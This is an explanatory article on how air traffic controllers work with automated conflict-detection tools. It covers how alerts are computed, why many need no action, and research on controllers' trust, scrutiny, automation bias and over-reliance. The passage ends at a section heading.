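# Trust, scrutiny and over-reliance: how air traffic controllers use automated conflict detection

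## Air traffic controllers and the tools that predict conflicts

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in an orderly way. Licensed controllers follow the traffic on a radar display and instruct pilots by radio. For decades, conflict-detection software has helped them by projecting the paths of aircraft forward and warning when two look likely to come too close. The controller has to judge whether a warning is real, decide what to do about it, and notice any danger the software missed. People often do a poor job of checking a machine that is usually right, though controllers have a reputation for doing it better than most.

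### Sectors, clearances and plans

Aviation authorities divide controlled airspace into sectors, and all but the shortest flights cross several. Before an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, the controllers of both sectors agree on the heading and level at which it will enter. UK controllers call this agreement a coordination. In *Trustworthy AI*, an observational study of two UK operations rooms, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report that failing to hand an aircraft over as agreed counts as bad controlling.

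Two controllers often share a sector. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*, an article in an online reference on aviation safety, describes the usual split. The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart minute by minute. The planner works mostly by telephone, agreeing with neighbouring sectors how traffic will enter and leave, and looks for problems further ahead. Neither outranks the other unless local rules differ, and each loosely monitors the other's work, although this is not a formal duty. SESAR JU's *A NEW MULTI-SECTOR PLANNER POSITION IMPROVES TASK SHARING*, from the European Union's air traffic research partnership, describes a newer set-up in which one planner serves up to two executives.

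The executive controller directs aircraft mainly by issuing clearances, which authorise a pilot to fly a certain route or climb to a certain level. Levels are given in hundreds of feet, so flight level 340 (FL 340) is roughly 34,000 feet. A pilot cleared to climb to FL 340 levels off there and stays until the controller issues a new clearance.

Clearances must preserve the separation minima. Under radar or similar surveillance, the standard horizontal minimum is 5 nautical miles (NM), about 9 kilometres, according to SKYbrary's *Separation Standards* (2025). National authorities may reduce it to 3 NM where their surveillance is good enough, and to 2.5 NM between aircraft lined up close to the same runway. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation* of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers sets 3 miles for airport-area traffic within 40 miles of a single conventional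 radar antenna and 5 miles beyond that. The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet at lower levels and 2,000 feet above FL 290, except where authorities allow 1,000 feet there too. Two aircraft need only one kind of separation at a time, so one may cross directly above the other if the vertical gap is large enough. A loss of separation occurs when they have neither, and a conflict is a loss of separation that is predicted to occur if nobody acts.

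SKYbrary gives an example of how much thinking controllers do before anything goes wrong. Flight IVB995 is about to enter a sector at FL 320 and wants to climb to FL 400. The planner sees that another flight, ABC123, is already at FL 400 and leaving by the same point, so plans for IVB995 to leave at FL 380. But a third flight, DJK0905, will cross its path at FL 360, so the planner advises the executive to clear IVB995 only to FL 340 at first. A few minutes later the executive notices that IVB995 is climbing quickly, talks it over with the planner, asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep climbing at that rate, and only then clears it to FL 380.

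The stop at FL 340 is typical of how controllers learn to work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic services. Trainees learn to issue instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. If the radio failed just after the first clearance, IVB995 would level off 2,000 feet below DJK0905. A controller who works this way needs to plan where each aircraft will leave the sector, at what level, and what is in its way. When a tool flags IVB995 and DJK0905, the controllers will often have already thought about the pair, so they can compare the warning with their own plan.

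### What the tools do and how far ahead they look

The case for helping controllers with prediction rests on ordinary human limits. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) rated controllers as weak at detecting rare, unexpected events and at extrapolating complicated flight paths through space and time. It rated their problem-solving highly, provided they had accurate information that stayed in view.

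Short-term conflict alert warns the controller of an existing or imminent breach of the separation minima, with up to two minutes' notice, according to the guidelines of EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation. In two minutes, two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close 30 NM. EUROCONTROL classes the alert as a safety net, meant only to catch what the controller has overlooked. Under its guidelines, providers should ignore the alert when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take.

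Medium-term conflict detection looks up to 20 minutes ahead, or 300 NM of closing distance for the same two airliners. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the tool notifies the planner, who assesses the pair. The planner may then ignore the warning because the conflict will not arise, change the conditions under which one aircraft enters or leaves the sector, or leave the problem to the executive. A "what-if" function lets the controller test whether a different route or level would cause a new conflict. The tool also displays some pairs that will stay properly separated but in which one aircraft blocks airspace the other might want. A related product, the tactical controller tool, looks up to about 8 minutes ahead and also checks clearances.

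The American equivalent of the medium-term tool combines flight plans, winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks to predict conflicts, and likewise offers trial planning. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* orders controllers to scan it actively and to evaluate each alert that it displays. (How such software computes an alert, and why so many alerts need no action, is a subject in itself.)

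Unlike the safety net, these longer-range tools exist partly to raise capacity and efficiency, and EUROCONTROL accepts that they may change how controllers work. Some reliance on them is part of the design, because they would save little effort if planners still had to check every pair of aircraft for conflicts themselves.

Resolution advisories go further than warnings by proposing a manoeuvre to the controller, such as a turn or a different level. (Pilots use the same phrase for instructions from the collision-avoidance system in the cockpit, which is separate equipment.) The National Research Council placed the automation of decisions on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help with the decision, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries that out if the human approves, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. The council put the gathering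 and processing of information on a separate scale, so a conflict-detection tool can be highly automated in what it computes and still be at level 1 for decisions. An advisory is higher on the decision scale and also gives the controller more to check. A warning about IVB995 concerns only one pair of aircraft, but a proposed turn also has to be safe for everything else in the sector and fit what the planner has agreed with the neighbours.

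Agents choose the instructions themselves, under human supervision or as advisers. Hawk and Falcon are experimental agents from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. As Carvell and colleagues explain, Hawk follows a decision tree that the researchers built from expert interviews and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft safely apart, and another then tries to shorten their routes and get them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon uses optimisation to adjust each aircraft's path, represented as a series of waypoints and levels, until the whole plan is safe and reasonably efficient. Both agents control simulated traffic in a digital copy of the airspace, where NATS instructors grade them on the practical parts of the course that human trainees take.

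Little of this higher automation has reached working controllers. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that operational tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". The closest to an exception, in their account, was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that was not yet in operation and relied on hand-built rules of thumb.

The January description still looks right for conflicts that are minutes away, but events in the United States since then may have made it out of date for planning an hour or more ahead. In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that a planned system would notify a controller that a slight change of path could remove a conflict "an hour and a half, two hours before the conflict even happens". Such a notice would suggest an action, though a very early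 one. The FAA launched a planning tool called SMART in September, though Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, describes it as an aid for traffic managers, who deal with congestion and weather. By November, according to Broderick (2026), in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, the agency had taken an AI-powered system nationwide.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

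Suppose that IVB995 is level at FL 340 and the pilot asks to climb to FL 380, through FL 360, where DJK0905 is flying. The two aircraft will come within 5 NM of each other in three minutes. The tool assumes a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, which would put IVB995 at FL 380 by then, 2,000 feet above DJK0905, so the display shows no conflict.

Trust is the controller's attitude, her expectation that the tool will help when she cannot be certain. The National Research Council summarised it as the question "Should I use it?" and named reliability as a main influence, while noting that perceived reliability may differ from actual reliability. Reliance is behaviour. A controller relies on the tool if she approves a climb because the screen shows no warning, or refuses it because the screen shows one. Trust and reliance do not always match. A controller with little faith in the tool may still rely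 on it when rushed, and one who thinks highly of it may check anyway out of habit. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of what controllers do at the console.

If IVB995 is heavy and climbs at only 750 feet per minute, it gains 2,250 feet in three minutes and is then just 250 feet above DJK0905. If the controller approved the climb because the display was empty, that was over-reliance, which means relying on the tool when it is wrong or when its output should be checked. Scrutiny means testing that output against independent information before acting. The controller could easily have done this by asking the pilot what rate of climb to expect, much as the executive does in SKYbrary's example.

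In the opposite case, the tool has the true climb rate and correctly shows a conflict. The controller has already dismissed several false warnings about climbing aircraft that morning, and she dismisses this one too and approves the climb. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a tool when it is right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) uses the older terms "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

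Complacency means monitoring the automation too little, as when the controller gets busy with another flight and leaves both the tool and the climbing aircraft unwatched. It is hard to identify. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that some researchers infer complacency only after an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular because it defines the cause by its result. Other researchers compare how often a person looks with how often they ideally should, which requires working out the ideal. If a tool almost never fails, checking it seldom may be a sensible use of attention, even though the person will still miss the rare failure.

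Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid that is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss what it did not flag (an error of omission). The slow climb that nobody questioned is an error of omission. An error of commission would occur if software proposed a turn for IVB995 that avoided DJK0905 but pointed IVB995 at ABC123, and the controller issued it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. The slow climb shows this overlap, because the controller assumed that no alert meant no conflict and also stopped watching.

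Their review gives little reason to expect controllers to be immune to complacency or automation bias. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do in a busy sector. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either.

By contrast, a UK controller told Procter and Rouncefield that the job required getting "good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". In 1998 the National Research Council observed that most reported incidents of excessive trust involved cockpit systems, though this may be mainly because controllers had so little automation at the time. A small survey found no significant difference between controllers and other operators, but it raised the possibility that controllers habitually check their tools. They might do so because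 they have their own plan to compare with the tool's output, because the tools have given too many false alarms, or because they are accountable for the result. Do controllers check such tools more than other operators check theirs, and if so, why?

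## How a conflict alert is computed and why many need no action

Controllers may check their tools because they have seen so many alerts that needed no action. An alert needs no action if no conflict would occur or if the controller is already dealing with it. Because real conflicts are rare, small errors in predicting where aircraft will go can easily produce more false alerts than there are real conflicts, even when the software has no fault.

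### From radar track to alert

Short-term conflict alert starts from surveillance data. Radar measures each aircraft's position, the aircraft's transponder reports its altitude, and tracking software uses successive measurements to estimate position and velocity in three dimensions. EUROCONTROL described the next steps in a 2009 reference design. On each cycle, perhaps every four seconds, a coarse filter discards pairs of aircraft that could not come close within the look-ahead time. The remaining pairs go through a finer calculation, which in its basic form projects both aircraft forward in a straight line at their present speed.

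Take two aircraft at the same flight level. Let r be the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and let v be its relative velocity, meaning the second aircraft's velocity minus the first's. After a time t, the relative position is r + vt. The square of the distance between them is then

r·r + 2t(r·v) + t²(v·v)

where the dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. This expression is smallest at

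t = −(r·v)/(v·v)

which is the time to closest approach. The miss distance is the length of r + vt at that time. If t comes out negative, the aircraft have already passed their closest point and are moving apart.

Suppose the second aircraft is 40 NM ahead and 6 NM to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 480 knots. Then r = (40, 6) and v = (−480, 0). The formula gives t = 19,200/230,400 of an hour, which is five minutes. At that point the aircraft are side by side, 6 NM apart. This is more than the 5 NM threshold, so the system issues no alert.

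Now suppose that the estimate of the sideways speed is wrong by 18 knots, so that v = (−480, −18). Closest approach is still about five minutes away, but an 18-knot drift covers 1.5 NM in that time. The predicted miss distance falls to about 4.5 NM, and a tool that looks that far ahead raises an alert. For an airliner flying at 450 knots, this error is a little over two degrees of heading. The same error has less effect at shorter range. Two minutes before closest approach, it would shift the prediction by only 0.6 NM, leaving a miss distance of 5.4 NM and no alert.

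Most pairs are not at the same level, so the software also has to account for height. The reference design calculates two intervals, one in which the aircraft are too close horizontally and one in which they are too close vertically. It registers a predicted conflict only if the intervals overlap. In the example with the 18-knot error, the aircraft are within 5 NM of each other from about 4 minutes 45 seconds to 5 minutes 18 seconds. Suppose one of them starts 3,000 feet below the other and climbs past it at 1,500 feet per minute. The vertical gap is then under 1,000 feet from 1 minute 20 seconds to 2 minutes 40 seconds, well before the aircraft are close horizontally, so there is no conflict. At 750 feet per minute, the gap is under 1,000 feet from 2 minutes 40 seconds to 5 minutes 20 seconds, which covers the whole horizontal interval, so the software registers a conflict.

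The thresholds are adjustable and can differ from the legal minima. EUROCONTROL mentions 800 feet as a possible vertical setting. It suggests measuring afterwards how close two aircraft came by dividing the horizontal distance by the horizontal minimum and the vertical distance by the vertical minimum, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. With minima of 5 NM and 1,000 feet, two aircraft 4.5 NM apart at the same level score 0.9. The score ranks encounters by closeness, but a score above 1 does not mean that separation was maintained. Two aircraft 4 NM and 900 feet apart have lost separation and still score 1.2.

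The software does not always display an alert as soon as it predicts a conflict. If the loss of separation is imminent, it alerts the controller immediately. Otherwise it waits until the conflict has appeared in enough recent cycles, because a noisy track can produce a spurious one for a cycle or two. It then checks how much time is left. Some versions also model a standard manoeuvre, such as a turn or a level-off, starting after a delay for the controller and pilot to react. EUROCONTROL suggests 50 to 70 seconds for this delay when only one aircraft has to manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft apart, the software holds the alert back for another cycle.

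### Where the predictions go wrong

Wind causes less trouble for a tool that extrapolates current motion, because radar measures ground speed, which already includes the effect of wind. Errors appear when the aircraft turns or climbs into different wind. A medium-term tool must calculate future ground speed from a wind forecast. If the forecast headwind is wrong by 18 knots, after 20 minutes the aircraft will be 6 NM ahead of or behind its predicted position, which is more than the standard separation minimum.

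Climb rates are also hard to predict because they depend on the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and how the pilot chooses to fly. In the example above, halving the climb rate turned a safe crossing into a conflict. Designers can allow for this uncertainty by testing a range of rates, such as the current rate plus and minus 10%. EUROCONTROL says such margins can give earlier warning of real conflicts but can also add unneeded alerts.

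During a turn, the straight line that the software draws from the aircraft's current heading swings round and may briefly point at another flight, falsely predicting a conflict. If the aircraft is turning towards another, a straight-line prediction may find the conflict late. Some systems therefore add a filter that projects the path around the turn, but this works only if the tracking software supplies a steady estimate of the turn rate.

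The remaining source of error is that the software has no information about what the controller and pilot intend to do. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the FAA, gives the example of two aircraft heading for the same point from opposite directions, one of which is due to turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. The software has no access to the flight plan, so it raises an alert, and the turn resolves the situation without anyone having to respond to the alert.

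The same thing could happen when IVB995 climbs to its safe stop at FL 340, below DJK0905. Software that extends the climb past that stop will predict that IVB995 passes through DJK0905's level, FL 360, and may raise an alert. Controllers who work in safe stages, as NATS teaches, can therefore get unneeded alerts.

One remedy is to give the software the cleared level, so that its predicted path for IVB995 levels off at FL 340. EUROCONTROL lists this as an option that reduces unneeded alerts, particularly when aircraft are about to level off. The drawback is that if the pilot climbs through FL 340 by mistake, software that uses the cleared level will give a later warning than software that projects a continued climb.

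Tools that use the flight plan can allow for a planned turn ten minutes away, which makes a look-ahead of 20 minutes practical, but their predictions depend on the plan being up to date. If a controller turns an aircraft by radio and does not enter the new heading, the tool goes on projecting the old route. It may then warn of a conflict that the turn has already removed, or miss one on the new route. The same can happen when the controller has decided on an instruction but not yet given it, because the tool has no record of it. A tool that extrapolates current motion does pick up a turn once the aircraft begins it, even if nobody has entered the new heading.

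Data sent down from the aircraft can supply some of the missing information about what pilots intend to do. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016) describes a version of short-term conflict alert that used the level the pilot had selected on the autopilot and the aircraft's rate of turn. The project tested it on recorded traffic and in live simulations of the Milan control centre. Unnecessary alerts fell by up to 26%, and warning times increased where they mattered. (The report calls these alerts "RAs", which usually means resolution advisories, but the passage is about the controllers' conflict alert.) The project also used data from Lyon to test another method, designed for busy airspace around airports, where aircraft often change course. The software considered both the straight-line path and other paths that crews were likely to follow, given the local traffic patterns.

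### Rare conflicts and the choice of threshold

Even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are real conflicts. It detects 95% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 pairs. On average, that gives 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones. The tool classifies about 98% of the pairs correctly, but only about a third of its alerts are real.

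The proportion of false alerts rises as real conflicts get rarer. If only one of the 1,000 pairs were a conflict, the same tool would produce about 21 false alerts for every true one. Controllers who plan well therefore make their own alerts less informative, because they remove most conflicts before the tool can detect them.

Making the tool harder to trigger would prevent some false alerts but also some correct ones. A threshold of 4 NM instead of 5 would have suppressed the false alert at 4.5 NM in the first example, and it would also suppress the alert for a pair that really was going to pass at 4.5 NM. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe this trade-off with signal detection theory, which treats the evidence from real conflicts and from harmless pairs as two overlapping bell curves. Moving the threshold changes how many cases from each curve trigger an alert. The table applies the theory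 to the invented numbers and holds constant the tool's ability to tell conflicts from harmless pairs.

| Threshold | Conflicts detected | Harmless pairs flagged | True alerts | Missed conflicts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to trigger | 87% | 0.5% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 64% |
| Original | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Easier to trigger | 99% | 8.5% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 84.2 | 11% |

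Making the tool harder to trigger removes three quarters of the false alerts but more than doubles the missed conflicts. An easier trigger prevents most of the misses but adds about 64 false alerts. Only better information, such as the selected level in the Milan tests, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Designers usually prefer false alerts to missed conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues write that a missed conflict could end in a collision, while a false alarm might at worst lead a controller to move an aircraft unnecessarily. EUROCONTROL likewise ranks timely warning of every conflict above limiting unneeded alerts, though it says that very long warning times do not justify an excessive number of unneeded alerts. For tuning a system, it sorts encounters by whether an alert is necessary, desirable, unnecessary or undesirable, with a fifth category, void, for encounters that exist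 only because of errors in the data. In practice, the aim is to alert controllers to all of the necessary cases, virtually all of the desirable ones, very few of the unnecessary ones and virtually none of the undesirable ones.

The line between these categories is partly a matter of opinion. In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, an aircraft is descending and about to level off safely, but the software has no record of its cleared level. Some organisations want an alert in this case, because a failure to level off could be dangerous. A controller who is confident that the pilot will level off might well call it a nuisance.

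The look-ahead time involves a similar trade-off. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that it has to be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the altitudes, decide what to do and speak to the pilot, and then for the pilot to respond and the aircraft to move. With a shorter time, more true alerts come too late to be useful, while a longer one means the software has to decide whether to alert before it has all the information, as happened with the aircraft that was 12 seconds from its turn. No setting works in every case. If one of two aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel runways suddenly turns towards the other, they lose separation almost immediately, however good the software is.

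The FAA has studied shortening the look-ahead time for controllers who handle traffic near airports. Its *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* says the setting was 40 seconds and a preliminary field study in 2018 suggested 30 or 35. The agency then ran an eight-week simulation with controllers from several sites, who did not know which setting they were using. It planned to publish the findings in the first half of 2024.

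### How many alerts need no action

How many alerts count as unnecessary depends heavily on the definition. In its 2017 guidelines, EUROCONTROL calls an alert a "nuisance alert" if it follows the software's rules correctly but is inappropriate in practice, and a "false alert" if there is no real situation behind it, as when a radar reflection appears as an aircraft. EUROCONTROL tells providers to keep both to an "effective minimum" but sets no number, because what counts as a minimum depends on local circumstances.

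Allendoerfer and colleagues define nuisance alerts more broadly, to include alerts about situations the controller is already resolving, repeats of earlier alerts, and alerts that concern only a neighbouring sector. They also include alerts raised because the software applies the radar minimum when the controller is using another kind of separation. For example, a pilot may have agreed to keep the other aircraft in sight.

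Researchers examined 607 conflict alerts from 5 American en-route centres and 17 facilities that handle traffic near airports. They counted a controller as having responded to an alert if the voice recordings showed the controller speaking to a pilot or another controller to address the situation. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route alerts or to 44% of those near airports. None of these alerts led to a recorded operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated, so the researchers counted them all as nuisances.

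They also gave higher estimates of unnecessary alerts, up to 87% en route and 81% near airports, which include alerts that gave controllers no new information. Of the aircraft that received a response, 67% received it before the alert appeared. Adding 67% of the 38% of en-route alerts that drew a response to the 62% that drew none gives about 87%, and the same calculation for traffic near airports gives a little over 81%. These estimates are rougher because the 67% counts aircraft instead of alerts and combines both types of facility. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) gave only the lower figures, 62% en route and 44% near airports, as its estimates of unnecessary conflict alerts.

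Many conflict alerts also ended too soon for a response to the alert to have been the cause. The researchers estimated that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognise an alert, respond and change the aircraft's path. En route, 31% of alerts lasted no more than 12 seconds, the time between two radar updates. Near airports, 36% lasted no more than 15 seconds. In these cases, either the controller had already acted or the situation had resolved itself.

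Silence on the radio is weaker evidence. A controller may say nothing because she checked the two aircraft after the alert and rightly decided to leave them alone, in which case the alert may still have been useful. She may also have missed the alert and been lucky. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell what the controllers knew at the time.

Judging alerts by their outcomes would be worse. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, drew its cases from a wider sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, none of which ended in a recorded operational error. By that test every alert was unneeded, including any that led a controller to prevent a collision. Counting those would require working out where the aircraft would have gone without the controller's instructions, which the study did not attempt. It instead used radar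 tracks to class 497 alerts from five facilities as true or false, in order to study whether false alerts slow controllers' responses.

The rates also depend on local traffic. In the FAA sample, 52% of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts and 43% of those in alerts near airports had some special status. They included military aircraft in airspace set aside for them and training flights whose manoeuvres the controllers had agreed in advance. Military aircraft in formation fly close together on purpose, so software that treats them as ordinary traffic will keep raising alerts. In a case study of the military control centre at Semmerzake in Belgium, EUROCONTROL blamed a large number of nuisance alerts on formation flights and on the many tracks from primary radar, which detects aircraft only by the radio waves they reflect.

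The American figures are nearly twenty years old and cover only the short-range alert, so they may not apply to newer software or medium-term tools. Yet IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, still drew on the 2008 study when it discussed unneeded alerts in a working paper, and repeated the observation that few others had evaluated the problem.

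## How controllers check a tool, and when checking pays

Controllers who receive many unneeded alerts still have to pick out the few that matter and notice when an empty display is wrong. To find out how they do this, Procter and Rouncefield watched them at work in two UK operations rooms. The research is part of Project Bluebird, which also produced the Hawk and Falcon agents, and one of its aims is to learn what controllers would need before they could trust such software.

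The method was ethnography, in which researchers observe people in their usual surroundings and ask them about what they are doing. For the 2025 paper, Procter and Rouncefield also sat in on simulator sessions for trainees and held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. They transcribed the discussions, which averaged an hour, and looked for recurring themes. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), they set out more exactly what controllers draw on when they doubt a tool.

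Studies like these can show what a check consists of, but they are much weaker evidence of how often controllers check, because neither paper counts checks or compares controllers with people in other jobs. A dozen people describing their own work may also make it sound better than it usually is.

### What a check consists of

In the 2026 paper, controllers draw on their knowledge of the situations in which a tool tends to go wrong, their understanding of how it works, the other tools on the desk, and their training. Suppose again that IVB995 is level at FL 340 and asks to climb to FL 380, through the level of DJK0905, and that the display shows no conflict.

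The check begins when the controller recognises a weak spot. Procter and Rouncefield call these "edge cases", and a climb through another aircraft's level is plausibly one, because climb rates are hard to predict. One controller described this recognition as thinking "I've been caught out here before". Without that thought, the controller has no particular reason to look further when the display is empty.

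Next she considers what the prediction depends on. In the upper airspace that Procter and Rouncefield describe, the tool detects conflicts using the clearances controllers have issued. A controller who knows this can work out why its prediction might be wrong. She may have turned one of the aircraft by radio and not yet entered the new heading, or the route and level may be right and the only doubt is how fast IVB995 will climb. Because she knows how the tool works, she can narrow the check to something that takes a few seconds.

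She then compares the tool with other sources, which Procter and Rouncefield call triangulating. The controller in their photograph sits in front of iTEC, a system that includes both a radar display and conflict detection, with more displays to the left. Our controller could recall from the radar how quickly IVB995 climbed to FL 340, or ask the pilot. The comparison is useful only if the second source is independent of the first. If two displays take their climb rate from the same table of aircraft performance, an error in the table will make both wrong, and they will still agree.

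Finally, UK controllers are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. This rule covers cases where nothing looks suspicious, in which the other three resources are of little use. But it is hard to follow literally, because the tools exist partly so that planners don't have to check every pair of aircraft. Controllers describe checking more selectively. One said that most of a tool's output was "spot on" and that only "the odd thing" called for caution. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that instructions do not prevent automation bias, which is another reason to doubt that the rule has much effect by itself.

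### Trust contours and the knowledge of the watch

Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" to describe how trust in a tool varies from one situation to the next, like height on a map. They object to treating trust as something a person either has or lacks. The contours separate situations where a controller can rely on the tool from those where she should be careful, and she redraws them as she gains experience. For a conflict-detection tool, two aircraft flying level on straight routes might be in the area of high trust, and a heavy aircraft in a climb well outside it.

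The idea makes sense of some remarks that otherwise seem to conflict. One controller said that 90% of a tool's output was good. Another, whom Procter quotes in an article Stuff republished in August 2026, recalled that everyone was nervous when the conflict alert system came out. They soon gained confidence in it, because its predictions were right "98% of the time, or whatever they are", and they learned the few situations where it was wrong. But a third controller complained that when controllers wanted to climb an aircraft, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed were never conflicts.

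These figures are impressions rather than measurements, and they may describe different tools, but they could all be roughly right. The invented tool that examined 1,000 pairs was right about nearly all of them, yet most of its alerts were false. A controller would rate such a tool much higher when thinking of all the traffic than when thinking of the last ten alerts.

Questionnaires about trust can miss how trust varies with the type of traffic. A controller who trusts a tool completely for level traffic and hardly at all for climbs might circle 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A colleague who feels lukewarm about everything the tool does might also circle 4, so the score doesn't show that only the first controller knows when to check.

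Controllers learn much of this from colleagues. They work in watches, groups of about 15 who regularly share shifts. One told Procter and Rouncefield about watching which levels and shortcuts other people use, then discussing the reasons with them. A controller can learn about a tool's weak spot this way without running into it herself. Watches also develop different habits with the same equipment. The controller who described these differences thought them unimportant because every watch is trying to control well, but they could mean that one watch knows about a fault and another does not. A watch could also share a mistaken belief about a tool.

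Controllers treat each other similarly. They leave more unsaid and take more shortcuts when they hand over aircraft to an experienced colleague whose style they know. They work more formally with someone newly qualified, spelling out their intentions and relying on the fact that the person has passed the same training. A new tool is like the newly qualified colleague, in that it has passed its tests but nobody on the watch has worked with it in heavy traffic.

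The two papers don't test whether the contours are in the right places. Controllers learn from the failures they notice. They can recognize a false alert within minutes, when the two aircraft pass well clear of each other. But they may not notice a missed conflict if one of the aircraft happens to turn, or if their own plan had already dealt with the problem. So they probably learn more from experience about a tool's false alerts than about its misses, which are more dangerous. A software update can also change where the tool is weak while controllers go on avoiding the old weak spots.

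### Why controllers might check closely

Controllers may not always have been suspicious of their tools. Procter and Rouncefield note that Bentley, Hughes and others, who studied UK controllers around 1992, did not find trust in technology to be a significant issue. At the time the main tools were radar and paper strips with the details of each flight. If controllers began checking closely when they got software that makes predictions, the explanation should lie in how they work with that software, and there are four obvious candidates.

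#### They can do the task by hand

Carvell and colleagues describe air traffic control as still a manual task, despite more than five decades of research on automating it. UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. Controllers who work out conflicts themselves all day can compare the tool's answer with their own.

The best-known evidence that such ability, or at least belief in it, matters comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments in which people operated the plant manually or with three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that tracked both ratings over time and allowed for each person's bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9%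 and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Researchers often summarise this research by saying that people hand a task over when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves. If so, a confident air traffic controller will rely on a tool less than a hesitant one who trusts it equally.

The participants Lee calls operators ran a simulated plant and had no aircraft to keep apart. The larger difficulty is that taking over a task is different from checking how the machine does it. A very confident person might ignore the automation without looking at its output, which is under-reliance if the automation was right. Controllers also can't go back to working by hand. Procter and Rouncefield write that nobody could manage today's traffic without decision-support tools. A controller may be able to work out whether any given pair of aircraft on her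 screen will conflict, but not have time to do this for every pair.

#### They answer for the outcome

A controller who approves a bad climb will have to explain it, whatever the display showed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, looked at whether this kind of accountability reduces automation bias. Students in one experiment and commercial pilots in another did simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors.

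*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 undergraduates, who identified targets in a simulated combat task using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among participants in the accountable condition.

Mosier and colleagues compared people who felt accountable with people who did not. The first group may simply have been more careful people, so the comparison does not establish what happens when someone is made accountable. When experimenters imposed demands for accountability on pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits, the demands had no significant effect on performance. Professionals may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

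Accountability is also a poor explanation for any difference between controllers and pilots, since pilots answer for their decisions too. And it can discourage scrutiny. A controller who expects blame for ignoring an alert that proves correct, but not for following a false one, has a good reason to follow every alert.

#### They have the evidence on screen

Controllers can see the positions and altitudes of aircraft for themselves on the radar display, while operators of some other systems get little more than a recommendation. People seem likely to check more when the means of checking is in front of them.

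In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that provides evidence against this. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while responding to four gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenter told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

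Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

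The participants were undergraduates who had done two short practice runs and were taking part for course credit, and the joystick needed constant attention. Controllers have trained for far longer and have much more at stake. Still, the result shows that evidence on the screen is not enough by itself to make people check the aid. The students responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it, because its help with ordinary events more than made up for the errors it caused. Those errors would not be apparent from the total score alone.

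Designers can also remove evidence without meaning to. On older radios, a controller heard a squeal when two pilots called at once, so she knew she had missed one of them. Some newer radios suppress the weaker signal, so the sound is clearer but she doesn't notice the missed call.

#### They have seen the tool err

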